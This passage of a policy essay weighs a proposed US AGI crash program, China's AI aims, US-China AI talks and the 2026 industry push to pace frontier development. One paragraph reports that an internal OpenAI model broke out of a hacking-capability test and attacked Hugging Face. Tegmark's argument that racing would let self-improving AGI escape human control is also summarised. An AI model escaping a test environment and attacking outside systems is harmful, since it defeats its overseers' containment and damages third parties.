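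Helberg's claim is much more plausible if "China" means some Chinese companies. Chan says DeepSeek and Alibaba both talk about trying to achieve AGI. Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Z.ai, does too. In a quote in ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, he proposes building a brain, giving it hands and feet, and letting it learn from what happens when it acts. These companies are serious, but they have much less money to compete with. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone.

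*Two Loops* leaves open whether Beijing focuses on cheap, open models and industrial use by preference or because it has too few chips. Chan thinks both play a part. The balance matters a lot for American policy, which could leave Chinese leaders alone for years if they simply don't believe in AGI. But if they want to build it and lack the chips, they might change course as soon as their chip factories catch up.

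There are small signs that China's approach is changing. At the country's main AI conference in July 2026, Xi again promoted open source and described AI as a public good, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026). Chinese lab leaders there reported no government pressure to stop publishing their models, but press reports indicated that Beijing was considering limits on exporting the most advanced ones. Such limits could mean that Beijing has started to see these models as strategic weapons, or just that it wants foreigners to pay for them.

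## Whether the United States should declare a race

Even if China wasn't trying to build AGI in 2024, an American crash program might have persuaded it to start. Mowshowitz wasn't optimistic about a plan for the United States to "very explicitly and publicly instigate a race" for decisive strategic advantage. He also doubted that the government could carry it out, even setting safety aside.

But he didn't reject The Project in all circumstances. In *AI #91* he wrote that "we might end up forced into doing The Project", and objected to starting it too early and in the most ham-fisted way possible. He didn't explain there what would force the country into it, but he had discussed this on a podcast shortly before.

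### The government project he might accept

*Zvi's POV*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, was recorded about a week after the November 2024 election, before the Commission's report came out. The host, Nathan Labenz, said he recoiled from the idea of an AI Manhattan Project, but Mowshowitz was more open to it. He said that if several companies were clearly close to AGI and pushing each other to go unreasonably fast, "a unified project seems better than a non-unified project". He thought government involvement was almost never the best solution, but that one American project would be clearly better than three to five companies racing to AGI, which was roughly what he expected by default.

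The commissioners' plan differed from this, despite the apparent agreement. They wanted contracts with multiple leading AI companies and didn't mention merging them. Their program could have paid the same three to five companies to race faster, which is the outcome Mowshowitz liked least.

Mowshowitz also thought there was time. He didn't expect a project to start in 2024 or 2025, and hoped that by 2026 people would know enough to decide better. Until then, he wanted to keep the option open while working toward a world that didn't need it. He acknowledged that once a project is inevitable, starting later may just make it more rushed, so he thought opposing one only made sense while there was some chance of stopping it.

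Mowshowitz also worried about how safety researchers would respond to a project they opposed. Suppose the government launches a project that a safety researcher thinks is a mistake, then offers her a job. She joins because she can probably make the project a little safer. But if officials can predict that every such researcher will join, they have one less reason to hesitate before starting. For this reason, Mowshowitz thought people shouldn't simply "roll over", though he would still help with a project that was better than the alternatives.

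None of this explains why he doubted the government could execute the plan. When Labenz asked what the original Manhattan Project should have taught us, Mowshowitz answered "better security for sure", presumably thinking of the Soviet spies who got into it. In August 2026, he complained in The Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison* that the White House had raised a "stupid concern" about Anthropic's model Fable, and that the company had to take the model down until it could persuade officials. If he's right, the episode is a reason to doubt the government's judgment about AI, but it's weak evidence about whether the government could run a large engineering project.

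### Could a race endanger Taiwan?

Mowshowitz took his most specific warning from Hammond, who noted that the United States was already winning through its private sector. Hammond argued that state backing would make AGI an explicit national security goal, and that China might take preemptive military action in Taiwan if it then saw itself as losing. He also expected the recommendation to speed up AI development while researchers still understood little about controlling powerful systems.

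His starting point was a matter of fact, and the commissioners agreed with it. A program that Congress funds to acquire AGI makes AGI an explicit national goal, almost by definition. But Hammond overreached when he took the report as a sign that the US government was treating short timelines to AGI "with the utmost seriousness", since the Commission only gives advice.

The rest depends on guesses about Chinese leaders. They would have to believe that AGI was near and that coming second would be a disaster, and Chan's testimony suggests that they don't. An American crash program could change their minds, since it would be about as strong a signal of AGI's importance as they could get. They would then have to decide that war was better than losing the race. An attack on Taiwan would certainly hurt the American effort, which depends on the island's chip factories, but it would also risk war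 with the United States. Beijing also has reasons unrelated to AI for wanting Taiwan and for hesitating to attack it. Mowshowitz called an invasion a "giant wild card" on the podcast.

It's also not obvious what state backing would add if China was already losing to private companies. The money wouldn't have changed much, because Kuiken's proposed budget was smaller than what Microsoft alone spent in 2025. Most of the effect on Beijing would have come from the announcement, which supports Mowshowitz's complaint about starting a race in public. It also makes the recommendation look unwise, since it would have carried most of the provocation of a crash program without adding much computing power.

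US officials have since talked about a race without creating the program. The White House titled its July 2025 AI Action Plan *Winning the Race*. At a House hearing that June, a lawmaker called DeepSeek's model "a weapon for authoritarian control" and wanted export controls to match the "speed, and cunning of the threat" (U.S. Congress, 2025). China hasn't attacked Taiwan, and Xi made a state visit to the United States in September 2026. This is some evidence that race talk alone is less dangerous than Hammond's argument might suggest, but his warning was about a state program, which nobody has tried.

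### Pick up the phone

Mowshowitz proposed talking to China instead, in two sections of that week's newsletter headed "Pick Up the Phone". The first covered a dispute over whether China required companies to get approval for generative AI models or only to register them. Experts who should have known disagreed, so Americans were guessing at Chinese policy when they could have asked China.

The second time, he pointed to an agreement from 16 November 2024, three days before the Commission published its report, in which Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Mowshowitz called this symbolic but important, because it showed that the two governments could reach agreements and might reach a more useful one next time. He also quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction and who thought China was "perfectly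 capable of seeing our common interest in not going extinct".

The statement is good evidence against the claim that China won't discuss AI risk at all, but much weaker evidence that China would agree to slow down AGI. Neither government wanted a machine to start a nuclear war, so they gave up almost nothing by promising to prevent it, and neither would have had to let inspectors in. A deal on AGI would require both countries to hold back a technology that each might think it needed.

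Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made this objection in an interview with ChinaTalk. If the two countries were about even, he said, "there will be basically nothing preventing both sides" from pushing ahead, because the technology has so much economic and military value. He allowed an exception for very strong evidence of danger. Anthropic likewise argues that democracies must lead in AI to shape the rules for it. Aschenbrenner similarly argues that a long lead would allow time for a safety pause. All of them think the United States would get more from talks, or need them less, if it were well ahead.

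Lack of trust makes the problem worse. Either side could promise to stop training and then continue in a secret data center, so a country that suspects cheating will keep training too. Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI employee who wants to slow the race, said transparency at home wouldn't be enough without "credible, verifiable international coordination".

In August 2026, Mowshowitz wanted governments to lay the physical groundwork for monitoring a deal before they had one. He had also pointed to a finding by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that anyone with enough information about a model's computations can reproduce them exactly. An inspector might therefore catch a false report by rerunning part of a company's declared work, though this wouldn't help with a data center the company hadn't declared.

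The two governments did agree to talk about AI in 2026, announcing what the White House called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" at the end of Xi's visit (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to refer to all AI, not just highly advanced systems. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced another round of talks for November and a communication channel for AI incidents.

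Such a channel could be useful. In July 2026 an internal OpenAI model broke out of a test of its hacking ability and attacked Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. If the target had been Chinese, Beijing might have thought the attack was an American operation, and a quick call could have mattered a lot. But in mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Two days later, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) described the two leaders as still far apart on anything more binding.

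Mowshowitz was right that talks were possible, even between governments that describe each other as rivals. But nothing the two governments have announced would slow either country down, so Amodei's objection remains untested.

### A suicide race or an Apollo program

Other critics of the recommendation disagreed about whether anyone should want AGI. *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project* (Tegmark, 2024), published the day after the Commission's recommendation, called an AGI race "a suicide race". Tegmark is president of the Future of Life Institute, which works to reduce extreme risks from technology. He argues that a system better than humans at general problem solving would also be better at AI research, so it could improve and copy itself at a terrifying rate. He says that nobody knows how to control such a system and that racing companies would have no time to find out, so even the winner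 would lose control of it.

He disagrees with the commissioners mainly about how likely that loss of control is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that declaring a race would cut the chance of China getting AGI first from 10 percent to 5 percent, but raise the chance of humans losing control from 10 percent to 20 percent. The race would be worth it only to someone who thought Chinese AGI was more than twice as bad as losing control. Tegmark would put the chance of losing control in any race far higher than 20 percent, and the commissioners never estimated it.

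Tegmark weakens his case by overstating it. He says the leading experts agree that nobody has a reliable way to control AGI, and cites the chief executives who warned in 2023 that AGI could cause extinction. Anthropic's Dario Amodei was one of them, but he thinks people can make the risks "very small" with the right choices, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). Tegmark also accuses the commissioners of "scientific fraud" for suggesting that AGI is almost certainly controllable, but they said nothing about control, which is a serious omission in itself.

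He wants the United States to build "Tool AI" to strengthen industry, science, health care and defense. That would avoid the danger he describes if such tools stayed well short of general intelligence, but he doesn't say how to keep them that limited, or what to do if China goes further.

Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, want AGI but think the Manhattan Project is the wrong model. Chessen is a former diplomat at RAND, and Martell was the Defense Department's first chief digital and AI officer. They prefer the Apollo program, which was public and civilian and had many uses beyond its main goal. They estimate that each program cost about 0.4 percent of national output a year, or $100 billion today, so they have a much larger effort in mind than Kuiken does.

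They argue that a secret military project would make the public afraid of AI, as the bomb helped make people afraid of nuclear power. They also reject the idea of AGI as a "wonder weapon" whose existence alone would decide a conflict. In their view, AGI will be more like electricity, and the country that uses it most widely will benefit most. They would therefore fund AI education, help for small businesses, shared data, safety research, new power plants, and technical approaches that companies neglect.

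This is a better plan than the Commission's if AGI spreads gradually through the economy. If Aschenbrenner is right that AGI would quickly lead to superintelligence, teaching small businesses to use it will make little difference. Chessen and Martell value safety research partly because accidents would make the public lose trust in AI, and they don't seriously consider an accident that nobody could recover from.

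They also hope that a peaceful, scientific program would alarm China less. But Apollo was also a race, and an American president announced it publicly. Their program would still make AGI a national goal, and they say AGI will be critical to defense. They warn that a Manhattan-style effort could become a contest in building power plants and data centers, at which China excels, but their own program would require a huge expansion of energy production. Chinese leaders as worried as Hammond's argument assumes would probably respond to the data centers, whatever the program was called.

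### From racing to pacing

By the summer of 2026, people inside the AI companies were worried about going too fast. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz counted 1,224 employees who had signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI research, in which AI builds better AI. They weren't yet asking anyone to slow down. Ball, by then at OpenAI, signed the letter and suggested that the effort could begin with just the United States and China.

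Mowshowitz endorsed the letter, and his view of slowing down resembles his 2024 view of The Project. He thought a general slowdown would be premature but wanted to be able to impose one. The Hugging Face attack made him less sure. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, in August, he still opposed a full pause but warned that this "could quickly change". He told Labenz that he would change his mind if AI research were automated on a large scale, or if biological or cyber weapons posed a threat that better defenses couldn't handle.

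Critics doubted the signatories' sincerity. In The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, the former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky said the signatories could just stop. The usual reply is that the companies face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing, whatever the others do, even though all would be safer if everyone slowed down. Geoffrey Irving, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks this is wrong because, if the work is dangerous enough, a company's best choice is to stop even if no other company does, and stopping makes it easier for others to stop. Mowshowitz didn't think things had reached that point, though he was much less confident than two weeks earlier.

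Hammond had moved from warning about a race to planning how to slow one. He proposed an agreement among American companies under section 708 of the Defense Production Act, the law behind the DX rating. The agreement would protect the companies from antitrust suits while they shared safety practices and coordinated delays. He put off the question of China until the companies had solved the problem domestically.

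In November, Amodei (2026) went further and outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. He also wants companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry was writing rules to benefit itself, according to *AI leaders beg*, published by Axios in December 2026. Karpf (2026), who wants more regulation, had raised a similar worry about Amodei's first essay in September in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* He agreed that commercial racing was dangerous, but didn't want the industry to police itself and pointed out that Anthropic was currently winning. The suspicion is reasonable, since costly rules hurt small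 competitors most. But the waiting period would mainly hold back whoever had the strongest model, and by Karpf's account that would often be Anthropic.

China is a harder problem for Amodei. If the American lead is only several months, a single wait of two or three months would use up a good part of it. China could take the lead after repeated waits if Chan is right that its labs can advance without copying American models.

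Mowshowitz thinks most people would accept a short delay if they thought about it calmly. He imagines someone in 2020 being offered AI that is always three months behind the best available, in exchange for a much lower risk of catastrophe. Only someone who expected explosive progress would mind much, he argues, and that person ought to be worried about safety. This is a good argument about consumers, but it doesn't work for rival governments, which care about who is ahead. He also thinks delaying public releases isn't enough, because companies would keep using their unreleased models to build better ones. The limits would have to cover training and the computing power available to those models.

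In 2024, Mowshowitz called one American project clearly better than several racing companies, but by August 2026 he didn't recommend either. A single developer would have no rival to outrun, so it could be careful and reserve some decisions for humans, but a small group would then hold enormous power. With many developers, competition would push people to hand more and more decisions to AI until humans no longer mattered much, an outcome nobody would have chosen. He thought people were "picking their poison", usually by avoiding the danger they understood best. He had more hope for agreements between OpenAI and Anthropic, which he thought might be the only two companies still in the race. He wanted Trump to start by promising not to bring antitrust cases against AI companies that cooperate on safety, and to open the same conversations with China.
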